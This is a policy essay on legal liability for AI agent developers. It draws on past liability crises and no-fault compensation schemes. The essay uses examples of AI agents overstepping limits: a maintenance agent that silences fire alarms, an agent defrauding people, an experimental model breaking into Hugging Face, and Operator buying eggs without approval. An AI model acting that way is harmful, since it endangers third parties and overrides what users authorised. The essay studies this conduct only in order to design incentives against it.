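The penalty for not disclosing an incident is weak because the developer pays it only if a victim sues and wins. Suppose victims win 90% of the time when the developer discloses an incident but only 10% when it hides one. Hiding is then cheaper unless the total award for a hidden incident is more than nine times the ordinary one. The extra damages would have to be more than eight times the compensation, which is close to the most that the Supreme Court usually allows as punitive damages. The penalty would work better for incidents that are likely to become public anyway, like the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim announced before OpenAI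 did.

The penalty for not hiring outside evaluators is more practical, because a court can easily check whether the developer hired any. In the alarm example, doubling the damages would raise the expected cost of not testing from $20 million to $40 million, which equals the cost of retraining, so a slightly larger award would make testing worthwhile. But a developer could choose a lenient evaluator or give a good one very little access. Outside testing also creates risks, and Anthropic's accident happened during a test with an outside partner.

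Personal liability would help with the judgment-proof problem. A director with $50 million can't pay for a $200 billion catastrophe either, but will make an effort to avoid losing the $50 million, and hiring an evaluator is an easy way to reduce that risk. The law would have to bar the company from reimbursing its directors or buying insurance for them, because otherwise they would have much less to fear.

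Holding developers liable for omitting a precaution that a rival uses could do the most for alignment. If one developer found a way to train agents not to interfere with alarms, the others would have a strong reason to adopt it. The inventor might want to publish the method, since that would oblige its rivals to spend money on it too. However, developers might informally agree not to adopt expensive precautions. Plaintiffs would also find it easier to identify a missing permission screen than a missing training method, so the law could spread restrictions faster than better training.

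Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these laws would fully remove developers' incentive to avoid investigating their models' risks, and wants the law to require such investigations and empower independent experts or officials to check them. An inspector could require the alarm test before the developer sold the agent, whereas a court can award extra damages only after the fire.

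## Past liability crises: safer products or abandoned ones

The lawsuits against AI companies are too recent to show much about deterrence. Makers of vaccines, small aircraft, medical implants and asbestos faced waves of lawsuits over a much longer period. If liability deters carelessness, their products should have become safer. Critics of liability usually complain that companies respond by dropping useful products and cutting research, which economists call chilling innovation.

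### Liability and research budgets

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found signs that liability both encouraged and discouraged innovation among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more research and more new products when those costs were low or moderate, but with less research and fewer new products when they were very high. For a company with average liability costs, the net effect was a 15% increase in research spending relative to the size of the business. The link was stronger for product research than for research into manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning their products.

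The study compares different companies, so it is weak evidence of causation. A company that makes novel and dangerous products would probably have both a large research budget and expensive insurance, even if neither affected the other.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) summarises an earlier study by Galasso and Luo of American states that passed laws, such as caps on damages, reducing what doctors could owe for malpractice. Patents on medical devices then fell significantly in those states. The likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that prevents injuries, and inventors respond to that demand. The result concerns patents, though, and some of the missing inventions may have protected doctors from lawsuits better than they protected patients from harm.

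A newer study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), matched lawsuits over medical devices with the new products that leading manufacturers introduced. After a wave of lawsuits, companies introduced fewer new products of the kind at issue, even if they hadn't been sued themselves. But they didn't cut back on other kinds of device or slow their patenting, and they appear to have developed safer devices. Litigation can therefore discourage a company from introducing some products while also pushing it to make safer ones.

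To see why the amount of liability matters, suppose a product earns $50 million a year before liability, and a safer design would cost $10 million a year and halve the expected damages.

| Expected damages with the old design | Profit with the old design | Profit with the safer design | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $40m | $35m | Change nothing |
| $40m | $10m | $20m | Make the product safer |
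| $100m | −$50m | −$10m | Stop selling it |

The company adopts the safer design if it expects damages of between $20 million and $80 million. If the safer design wouldn't reduce the damages, the company never adopts it and stops selling once expected damages pass $50 million. A company that can't tell whether it will owe $40 million or $100 million may also stop selling.

### Vaccines before 1986

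In the early 1980s, many parents blamed the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) for their children's seizures and disabilities. Families filed only nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011).

The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) explains that a maker was not liable for a vaccine's unavoidable side effects if the vaccine was properly manufactured and came with an adequate warning. But some courts had begun to expand the duty to warn. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld an award against a polio vaccine maker that had put a warning in the package, because a Texas clinic had not passed the warning on to a child's mother.

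Two verdicts in 1984 made matters worse. An Idaho jury awarded $1.1 million to a child on the theory that Lederle Laboratories could have sold a safer DTP vaccine. After hearing that the older injected polio vaccine was safer, a Kansas jury awarded $10 million, including $8 million in punitive damages, to a parent who had caught polio from a vaccinated child. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) objected that both verdicts rested on the idea that the country should have had a different vaccine policy. The Kansas Supreme Court overturned the $10 million verdict in 1986, after companies had already made their decisions.

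Companies had paid out little. Four manufacturers told the National Research Council that they had spent about $2 million on settlements over the previous decade and another $1.8 million on legal defence. But they had 166 suits pending, and the typical claim was for several million dollars. Lederle's estimate that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales looks exaggerated. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes a calculation that the total claimed in 1984 was a little over 20 times that year's sales of the vaccine, and plaintiffs rarely get everything they claim.

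Manufacturers reacted to the fear of liability rather than the payments. By December 1984 Wyeth and Connaught had stopped distributing DTP vaccine, leaving only Lederle, some of whose batches had failed its quality checks. In *Diphtheria-Tetanus-Pertussis Vaccine Shortage*, the CDC told doctors to postpone the fourth and fifth doses so that babies could have the first three. But according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, Wyeth kept making the vaccine and sold it to Lederle at cost, and Connaught returned to full distribution in April 1985.

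A dose of DTP vaccine cost 12 cents in 1980 and $2.80 in 1984, when Lederle's production cost was 20 cents, according to Medtech Insight. The price reached $11.40 in 1986, though Lederle's lack of competitors may explain some of the rise. Pink Sheet reported that the price later fell to $5.41, before a federal tax of $4.56, and that Lederle's president credited fewer lawsuits and the new federal compensation programme. Manning (1996) estimates that because of the change in liability, about a million fewer children were properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines by 1985.

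It is much less clear that the lawsuits produced a safer vaccine. Japan had been using a pertussis vaccine with milder side effects since 1981. Wyeth began testing one in the United States in 1984, at the height of the litigation, which is consistent with deterrence. But American regulators did not approve the first such vaccine until the end of 1991, three years after the makers had gained protection from most lawsuits. Milder side effects also would not have reduced the largest claims much. Later research suggested that many of the disabled children had a genetic form of epilepsy. A company that has to pay for injuries its product didn't cause won't save much money by making the product safer.

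Evidence from vaccines suggests that liability reduced the supply of existing vaccines more than the search for new ones, though only four protected vaccines were studied. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995 and found that the 1986 law's protection from lawsuits increased production of the four vaccines it covered. The law didn't generally increase clinical trials, but making Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pay for vaccines did. In *Health Policy and Technological Change*, the economist Amy Finkelstein found an increase in clinical trials, but her study combined the 1986 law with two policies that increased demand.

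### Small aircraft

American manufacturers sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute the decline to liability costs, which rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. But most of the decline came between 1979 and 1983, during two recessions and a period of very high interest rates, when few people were borrowing to buy aircraft. *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability* (1993) lists liability as one of several possible causes, though the one the industry complained about most.

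Before 1994, an aircraft manufacturer could be sued over any aircraft it had built, including those from the 1930s. Improving the design of new models did not reduce the risk from the thousands already flying. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for aircraft more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, cite a government report that lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna, which had stopped making small propeller aircraft in 1986, started again. According to the encyclopedia entry *General Aviation Revitalization Act*, production recovered but stayed below 1970s levels, and prices kept rising.

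The Act also created an unusually good experiment, because owners lost the right to sue the manufacturer when their aircraft turned 18. The manufacturer could not change the design of an aircraft it had already built, so any change in safety had to come from the people who owned and flew it. Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft and found that losing the right to sue reduced the annual chance of an accident by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. In the published version, which Tabarrok describes in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), the reduction is 13.6%.

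Owners seem to have become more careful once nobody else would pay. They retired old aircraft sooner and flew far less at night, when crashes are more often fatal. The result was nearly the same for aircraft that turned 18 in later years, and there was no effect when the analysis was repeated as if the law had passed in 1987. A direct comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft showed a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

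Nelson and Drews also conclude that liability made flying more dangerous, but for a different reason. High prices for new aircraft kept old ones in service, which they estimate raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. High prices also drove some buyers to home-built kit aircraft, which crash more often. These estimates depend on the claim that liability caused the collapse in sales. If recession caused half of the collapse, liability is much less to blame for the old fleet.

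Neither study measured whether fear of lawsuits led manufacturers to design safer aircraft, which is the question that matters most to supporters of liability. Helland and Tabarrok deliberately held the design constant. They do show that making the manufacturer pay can give others less reason to be careful. Similarly, if the developer of the maintenance agent always pays for fires, the factory has less reason to keep the agent away from the alarms.

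### Medical implants

In the 1980s, Vitek sold a popular artificial jaw joint that contained about five cents' worth of a DuPont polymer. DuPont had warned that it did not make the material for medical use. The joints began to break up inside patients, and after Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, the patients sued DuPont.

DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits it faced over ten years cost it more than $40 million, or about $61,000 each. The material at issue had earned it a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992 after similar litigation over breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Suppliers had little to lose by leaving, since implants brought in about 0.005%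 as much revenue as their other markets.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on inventors of other implants, such as heart valves and artificial hips. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the products' own failures would have discouraged research anyway. After 1990, patents on implants fell by 36% relative to patents on other medical devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. A general loss of interest in implants therefore can't explain the whole fall. DuPont and the other polymer makers didn't reduce their own research, because their other customers still wanted it.

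Congress exempted suppliers of raw materials from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents began to recover four or five years later. The authors estimate that the missing devices cost $4.1 billion a year or more. They didn't subtract the harm some of those devices would have done. Two popular implants had just injured thousands of people, so the net loss could be much smaller.

This is the clearest case of chilling, and it happened without any verdict against DuPont. The company could not have avoided the lawsuits by making a better polymer, because the alleged fault lay in how Vitek had used the material, so the only precaution DuPont could take was to stop selling it.

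### Asbestos

Asbestos manufacturers knew about the danger for decades. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor advised against telling workers who weren't yet disabled that their X-rays showed lung damage.

For a long time this silence cost the companies very little, because workers' compensation laws barred most employees from suing their employers and the cancers typically appear 20 to 50 years after exposure. Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation since 1936, won a case against the manufacturers for failing to warn him, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1973, after his death. Many others then sued. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 suits pending. Since 1995, the trust that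 took over its debts has paid victims a tenth or less of the value of their claims. The RAND Corporation later estimated that by 2002 about 730,000 people had filed claims, that defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion, and that victims had received 42% of that money.

Delay explains much of why liability failed to deter companies. At an interest rate of 8%, damages of $100 million payable in 30 years are worth only about $10 million today. The managers who would have to pay for better ventilation this year will have retired by then, and the company may no longer exist. The prospect of liability probably also made companies more secretive, since workers who had been warned would have known whom to sue.

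The lawsuits did help to get rid of asbestos. American use peaked in 1973, the year of Borel's victory, and had fallen by about 98% by 2000. Regulators had begun limiting workers' exposure in the early 1970s, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. But companies went on abandoning asbestos after a court struck down most of a federal ban in 1991, which suggests that liability and the product's terrible reputation contributed to the decline. Liability works as it should when a company abandons a product that kills its users and has safer substitutes, although with asbestos this happened about 40 years late.

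### What the companies could have changed

| Industry | What companies were paying for | Could a safer product have lowered the bill? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTP vaccine | Injuries, many of which the vaccine probably didn't cause | Only partly | Raised prices; two of three makers stopped distributing |
| Small aircraft | Crashes of aircraft up to several decades old | Not for aircraft already flying | Stopped making some models until the law changed |
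| Implant materials | Legal fees over another company's device | No | Refused to supply implant makers |
| Asbestos | Diseases from exposure decades earlier | Not by the time of the lawsuits | Went bankrupt or changed products |

The four episodes fit the pattern that Viscusi and Moore found, since liability costs were very high relative to sales and companies left the market. But they suggest that high costs are only part of the explanation, because companies in each industry could do little or nothing to reduce what they owed by improving the product. The medical device makers in Galasso and Luo's newer study could redesign their own devices, and seem to have done so.

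These industries are also a biased sample, because they are famous for what went wrong. Historians rarely write about a manufacturer that faced a few lawsuits, fixed a guard on a machine and carried on. The cross-industry studies are therefore a better guide to what liability usually does, though the crises are more useful for working out when it fails.

### The insurance crisis of the 1980s

Vaccine and aircraft makers also faced a wider insurance shortage in the mid-1980s. Between 1984 and 1986, the premiums that American businesses paid for general liability insurance roughly tripled, and some businesses could not buy it at any price. Towns closed playgrounds, and midwives lost their coverage. The cost or lack of insurance may therefore explain some of what looks like fear of juries in the vaccine and aircraft industries.

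In 1987, the law professor George Priest blamed the courts for making companies liable for so many kinds of injury that insurers could no longer group similar risks together. In his account, low-risk companies found the average premium too expensive and dropped out, which raised the average for those that remained. In *Product and Occupational Liability* (1991), Viscusi similarly attributed the growth in litigation to changing legal standards, and thought the courts had become too ambitious in judging product designs.

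Other economists blamed the insurance business itself. Insurers collect premiums years before they pay claims and invest the money in between. Suppose a $100 claim will fall due in five years. At an interest rate of 14%, roughly what US government bonds paid in 1981, an insurer needs $52 today to cover it. At 7%, the rate by 1986, it needs $71, which is 37% more with no change in the law. For a claim due in ten years, the increase is 88%. Insurers had also cut prices too far in the early 1980s because they wanted more premiums to invest. When losses arrived, they were short of capital and sold less cover until they had rebuilt their capital.

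In 1988 a group of state attorneys general began suing insurers, alleging that they had conspired to restrict what liability policies covered. The insurers eventually settled. The alleged conspiracy mostly concerned the wording of policies, so it would explain why coverage was missing better than why premiums tripled.

Falling interest rates can't explain a tripling either, but they and the shortage of capital explain the timing much better than Priest's theory does, because courts had been expanding liability for 20 years while premiums jumped in two. Priest's theory better explains why the crisis was worst in the kinds of insurance where claims arrive late and depend on future court rulings. Many states limited damages in 1986, just before the market recovered, so the recovery doesn't show which explanation is right.

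Similarly, if insurers stop covering AI agents during a bad year for the insurance market, developers may withdraw products for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous those products are.

### How agent developers compare

An agent developer has one large advantage over the companies in these episodes, because it can change a product after selling it. Cessna couldn't redesign a 1956 aeroplane that a customer already owned, but a developer that runs the maintenance agent on its own servers can replace every copy in a day, so old versions needn't leave it with decades of claims. The exception is a model that anyone can download, because old copies may keep running for years after the developer has fixed the problem.

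This puts developers in the middle row of the calculation above, where liability leads to a safer product, if they know how to make the agent safer. For alarms, they can do so cheaply by blocking the agent's access. If a tendency survives every attempt to train it out, no safer design exists, and a developer that owes enough in damages will stop selling the agent for that kind of work.

Frontier AI also resembles the vaccine industry in having few producers. Ramakrishnan describes a handful of companies that together spend hundreds of billions of dollars. With so much invested, none is likely to give up on AI because of a few factory fires, whereas DTP vaccine was a minor product for the drug companies that stopped distributing it. The AI companies are more likely to leave particular markets. If they all left factory maintenance at once, some factories would turn to free models adapted by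 people with no money to pay damages. Nelson and Drews found a similar effect in aviation, where high prices led pilots to switch to home-built aircraft.

A developer can also end up in DuPont's position. Suppose a small company builds the maintenance agent on a large developer's model and pays $20,000 a year to use it. After a serious fire, the small company goes bankrupt and the neighbour sues the developer. Even if the developer wins, it has spent $500,000 on its defence, equal to 25 years of revenue from that customer. The developer might then refuse to supply such companies, or demand proof that they are insured, as some of the remaining implant suppliers did. Galasso and Luo expect this problem where harm is hard to predict and many of the companies building on a common input are small, and they name AI as a natural example.

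The comparison with DuPont fits chip makers and data centre owners much better than it fits a model's developer. DuPont's polymer caused no problems in the many other products that contained it, and DuPont had no say in the design of the jaw joint. A model's developer trains the behaviour that may cause the harm, so making the developer pay can lead to a better model. Chip makers and data centre owners can't retrain the agent, so a lawsuit would mainly make them choosier about their customers.

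Harm from agents can appear much faster than harm from asbestos. An agent's error could burn down a factory the same night, and the developer may be in court while the people who trained the agent still work for it. But an agent that writes software could leave a security hole that nobody exploits for ten years. Liability for such slow harms would deter very little, particularly at a young company that isn't sure it will exist in two years.

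Legal uncertainty is the most worrying similarity to the 1980s. Like vaccine makers in 1984, AI developers face unsettled rules and large claims, with almost no public record of what defendants pay when they lose. If judges quickly made clear which precautions they expect, developers could compare the cost of those precautions with the damages they would avoid. Until then, some may behave like Wyeth and Connaught, whose decisions depended less on what they had already paid than on what a jury might award next.

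None of the four industries risked a single accident that would cost more than its insurers and its own assets could cover. Even the asbestos claims, which bankrupted dozens of companies, came in over several decades. These episodes are therefore useful evidence of how a developer would respond to liability for fires, frauds and break-ins, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it at once.

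## No-fault compensation and limits on liability

A no-fault scheme is a fund or insurance that pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless, usually in place of a lawsuit. The 1986 law that protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits also created a federal fund of this kind. With a similar fund for AI agents, the factory's neighbour would not have to prove what the developer should have tested or how it should have trained the agent. But the developer might also have no financial reason to prevent the next fire.

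The designers of a no-fault scheme must decide who pays into it, what an injured person must show, whether that person can still sue, and whether a company's payments rise with the harm it causes. Insurers call this last feature experience rating, and it largely determines whether the scheme deters carelessness.

### What the developer pays

Under tort law, a developer that can afford the damages expects to pay q × L for an accident, where L is the loss and q is the chance that the victims sue and win. Under a fund that replaces lawsuits, it expects to pay:

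e × c × b × L

Here c is the chance that a victim claims and qualifies, b is the share of the loss that the fund pays, and e is the share of that payment that the fund charges back to the developer responsible.

Suppose an agent defrauds strangers of $1 million each, and one victim in five would win in court. The developer expects to pay $200,000 in damages per fraud. If a no-fault fund covers only 60% of each loss but nine victims in ten qualify, it pays out $540,000 per fraud on average.

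| How the fund charges the developer | Expected payment per fraud |
|---|---|
| The full cost of its own claims (e = 1) | $540,000 |
| Half the cost of its own claims (e = 0.5) | $270,000 |
| The same levy whatever happens (e = 0) | $0 |

With these numbers, the fund deters fraud better than the courts do if it charges back more than 37% of the cost. A flat levy doesn't deter fraud at all, however much the fund pays victims.

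### Workers' compensation

A no-fault scheme probably already covers the burnt worker. American employers generally have to insure their workers against injuries on the job. The insurance pays medical bills and usually about two-thirds of lost wages, but nothing for pain. In return, the worker can't sue the employer for negligence. The worker can still sue the developer, because it isn't the employer.

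Large employers' workers' compensation premiums depend heavily on their own claims, while small employers mostly pay the average for their industry. Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, compared death rates and benefits among American workers in the early 1980s. They estimated that without workers' compensation, deaths at work would rise by more than 20%. Generous benefits could make workers less careful, but employers' efforts to hold down their premiums seem to have outweighed this effect.

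This is good evidence that no-fault schemes can deter, but the comparison is with having no compensation, not with a working tort system. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because nearly every state already required the insurance. States' switch from negligence suits to workers' compensation in the early 20th century is closer to the choice AI policymakers face, and the evidence on it is mixed. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery fell after the switch. Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose, perhaps because miners worked with little supervision and the owners couldn't cheaply make them more careful. A developer that controls an agent's training and permissions is more like the owner of a dangerous machine, who can put a guard on it, than like a mine owner.

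Kniesner and Leeth found little evidence that federal safety inspections had reduced workplace accidents. They concluded that workers' compensation, tort law and public education had done more to keep deaths low. If they are right, making companies pay for injuries can improve safety even where regulation is weak.

### The vaccine programme

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella costs $2.25 in tax. A maker that halves its vaccine's side effects pays the same tax as before.

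The original tax did vary with risk. Congress set it at $4.56 for the DTP vaccine, $4.44 for measles, mumps and rubella, and 29 cents for polio, then replaced these rates with the flat one in 1997. But the original rates depended only on the type of vaccine. A pertussis vaccine with milder side effects fell into the same $4.56 category as the old one, so the tax gave manufacturers no reason to develop it. If a fund for AI charged one rate for all "maintenance agents", the charge would likewise give developers no reason to build a safer one.

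An injured person has to apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer. If the injury appears in an official table and began within the listed time, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant has to prove causation. Awards cover medical costs and lost earnings. They also cover pain and suffering and death, each subject to a $250,000 limit that Congress set in 1986. The programme also pays claimants' reasonable legal fees, usually even when they lose. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, puts its total awards at over $4 billion.

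Congress wanted decisions within 240 days. In a 2015 assessment of nearly three decades of cases, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom found that claims often took years and that the proceedings had become adversarial. Claimants didn't have to prove fault, but the parties still argued over causation, which had always been the difficult question. This is a strong reason to doubt that a fund would settle AI claims quickly. Causation in the factory fire is fairly easy to establish if the log shows that the agent silenced the alarm. It would be much harder to decide whether a trading agent malfunctioned or merely lost money in a falling market.

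The flat tax may have done little harm to vaccine safety, because regulators must approve each vaccine before anyone can sell it. That requirement gives manufacturers much of the incentive to make vaccines safe that the tax doesn't. Copying the tax for AI without such a regulator would be a mistake.

### New Zealand

New Zealand abolished most lawsuits over personal injuries in 1974. Its Accident Compensation Corporation pays for treatment and replaces 80% of lost earnings after an accident of almost any kind. Employers, workers and vehicle owners fund it through levies, and general taxes cover much of the rest. Injured people can still sue for exemplary (punitive) damages, but only in extreme cases.

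The corporation adjusts large employers' levies for their claims, within limits. It does not send a bill to the maker of a product that injures someone. If the factory were in Auckland, the corporation would pay the burnt worker, the factory's levy might rise, and an American developer would pay nothing for the burns. (The neighbour could still sue over the building, because the scheme covers only injuries to people.)

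New Zealand's roads didn't become obviously more dangerous after no-fault compensation replaced most personal injury lawsuits in 1974. Craig Brown, who studied the change in 1985, found no sign that drivers had become less careful. But the government had lowered the speed limit a few months earlier because of the oil crisis, which could have hidden a small effect. Drivers also risk dying in their own accidents, which gives them a reason to be careful that software companies lack.

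### No-fault car insurance

Haykel counts twelve American states with no-fault car insurance. After a crash, each driver claims on their own insurance for their injuries, and can sue the other driver only if the injuries are serious enough. A careless driver therefore doesn't pay for most of the minor injuries they cause.

Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared road deaths across all the states from 1970 to 1998 and concluded that no-fault laws had increased them by 5% to 10%, even though people could still sue over deaths. The likely explanation is that the driving that causes small accidents also causes fatal ones, so weaker liability for small accidents led to more deaths. An agent that silences nuisance alarms could likewise cause many small losses and an occasional disaster, so a flat-rate fund for small losses could also make large ones more common.

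The finding is disputed. A 2001 study by David Loughran at the research organisation RAND found no effect of no-fault insurance on accidents. States also chose when to adopt these laws, and their roads were changing for other reasons, so the laws' effect is hard to isolate. The percentage is weaker evidence than it appears, though it is in the direction the theory predicts.

### Nuclear plants

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with accidents that could bankrupt whoever caused them. It provides for compensation in two layers:

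1. The operator of each large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay in yearly instalments, and only after an accident.

With about 95 reactors and a small surcharge, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything more. In an accident that the regulator classes as "extraordinary", operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The regulator decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 wasn't serious enough to qualify. Insurers paid about $71 million for that accident, and the industry has never had to use the second layer.

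Suppose a nuclear accident does $10 billion of damage. Private insurance pays $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors pay the rest, at $100 million per reactor. A company with one reactor pays the same amount whether the accident was its own fault or another company's. If it was at fault, it therefore pays only about 1% of the damage covered by this second layer. Its main financial reason to be careful is that it would lose its own plant in an accident.

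But each nuclear operator could also owe $100 million if another's carelessness causes an accident. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, though fear of public opinion and regulators could explain this as well as shared liability does. Sharing costs would probably work better among AI developers because there are so few. If five developers shared the damage equally, the one responsible would bear 20% of it, and each would have far more at stake in the others' safety than a nuclear operator does.

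The cap creates the same problem as bankruptcy, except that it also affects companies that could pay. In the earlier catastrophe example, a $5 billion cap would lead even a developer that could pay any award to stop at the basic safety regime.

| Scheme | Who pays | Can the victim still sue? | Does a company pay more if it causes more harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Employers | Not the employer, but others | Yes, if it is large |
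| Vaccine programme | Vaccine makers, through a tax | Only after applying, and not over the design | No |
| New Zealand | Employers, workers, vehicle owners, taxpayers | Rarely | Large employers do; product makers don't |
| No-fault car insurance | Each driver's own insurer | Only over serious injuries | Partly |
| Price-Anderson | Reactor operators | Yes, up to the cap | Slightly |

### A fund for harm by agents

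In February 2025 a *Washington Post* reporter let OpenAI's agent Operator look for cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking him. Haykel uses the incident to show that an agent can get past safeguards designed to stop such purchases. A $31 loss is too small to sue over. A claim for a larger sum could also fail because the reporter had logged the agent into his grocery account, and in four states and the District of Columbia a victim who is even 1% at fault usually recovers nothing in negligence. A fund could repay such losses and still charge the developer for them.

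Suppose every developer of business agents has to join a fund that pays an average of $100,000 per incident. Developers A and B have 10,000 customers each, but B's agents cause four times as many incidents. The fund first charges a flat levy of $500 per customer, then switches to charging each developer for the claims its own agents cause. The figures are invented and leave out the cost of running the fund.

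| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 20 | 80 |
| Cost to the fund | $2m | $8m |
| Flat levy | $5m | $5m |
| Saved by halving incidents under the flat levy | $0 | $0 |
| Levy based on its own claims | $2m | $8m |
| Saved by halving incidents under that levy | $1m | $4m |

If B could halve its incidents by spending $3 million a year on better training, it would do so only under the second levy. The fund might later cut the flat levy to reflect its lower costs, but B would get back only $2 million of the $4 million it had saved the fund. A would get the other $2 million without having done anything to reduce incidents. If 20 developers of the same size shared the fund, B would get back only $200,000.

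Under the flat levy, A also pays $3 million more than its agents cost the fund. Haykel warns that if membership were voluntary, developers with the safest systems would leave, and the fund would have to raise its rates for the rest. Experience rating removes most of A's reason to leave.

Basing premiums on a developer's claims record works less well for rare accidents. A small developer whose agents cause a serious fire once every five years on average has an 82% chance of having no fire in a given year. A developer whose agents cause fires twice as often has a 67% chance. One year without a fire is therefore weak evidence of safety, and an insurer setting the next year's premium would rely mostly on the industry average. The fund could instead bill the developer after each fire. That would preserve the incentive even if nobody could predict the fires, but a small developer might be unable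 to pay. For a catastrophe, there would be no useful claims record, and the fund would have the same trouble estimating the risk as juries and insurers do.

Experience rating also gives developers a reason to keep claims off their record. Just as an employer can pressure an injured worker not to file, a developer can argue that the user had approved the purchase, or keep logs too incomplete to show otherwise. The fund could counter this by presuming that the agent acted without approval whenever the developer can't produce a log.

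### What scholars have proposed

Yoshikawa (2020), in *Sharing the Costs of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the most radical version. Yoshikawa argues that victims will struggle to attribute AI injuries to negligence or a defect, so the United States should adopt a universal scheme, modelled on New Zealand's, that covers all accidental injuries to people. The scheme would abolish tort claims, be funded by general taxes and operate alongside safety regulation.

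This would be very good for the burnt worker, who wouldn't have to find out whether a person, a machine or an agent was responsible. But the developer's payments wouldn't depend on its agents, so e would be zero and deterrence would depend entirely on the regulation. Yoshikawa also expects AI's complexity to make regulating it in advance increasingly difficult, which is a reason to keep some liability.

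Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* would also remove the fault requirement, but would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI. Logue argues that consumers can't be expected to respond to the risk, partly because their health insurers charge them the same whichever AI products they use. Logue's proposal keeps e close to 1 and is the better proposal for deterrence, but it wouldn't compensate victims of an agent's fraud or hacking, who suffer no physical injury. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) similarly recommends strict liability for some AI harms and closer oversight of agents. It adds that lighter rules may suit technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. RAND (2022) asked interested parties to assess both national and state no-fault insurance for self-driving cars.

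Haykel suggests starting with pilot schemes in narrow areas. A scheme for financial agents could reimburse unauthorised transactions above a minimum size. Haykel worries most that nobody has enough data to set the levies, so the federal government would also require developers to report incidents. Haykel also recognises that pooling the costs could lead developers to spend less on safety, and so prefers schemes that preserve some liability.

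One of Haykel's models is the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which can pay victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. For the factory fire, the fund would pay the neighbour within months and take over the claim against the developer. It would handle hundreds of similar cases, so it could afford engineers who know how to test agents, and its money wouldn't run out during a trial. If the law made the developer repay the fund without proof of fault, the neighbour would get quick compensation and the developer would still pay for the fire. If the fund had to prove negligence, it would face the same difficulties as the neighbour, but with better experts.

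This arrangement also works for agents that have not been sold. The experimental model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers, so a levy per customer would have raised nothing for it. A fund with a right of recovery could have paid for the clean-up and then reclaimed the money from OpenAI.

### Protection in exchange for compliance

Some legislators would limit lawsuits without creating a fund. Under a safe harbour, a developer that meets certain conditions gets protection from liability. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would protect developers from claims over errors their AI makes while a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other licensed professional is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to:

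- publish a model card describing the training data, test results, limitations and safeguards
- publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including its system prompt, any constitution used in training and the guidance given to human raters
- explain the known ways in which the product fails to the professionals who use it
- update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure.

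The developer could keep trade secrets out of the published instructions only if they were unrelated to safety. It would lose its protection if it acted recklessly or if a late update caused the harm.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, argues that it "creates predictable standards that encourage safer AI development" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Professionals would remain responsible for their advice, which could preserve some pressure on developers. A doctor who pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to choose a better agent, and so does the doctor's insurer. The published documents would help them compare agents.

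Haykel objects that the industry has no settled standards for such documents, so professionals may receive incomplete or outdated information. The larger problem is that a doctor can switch to another agent but can't retrain this one. The update rule also depends on what the developer "discovers", which gives the developer another reason not to look for failures.

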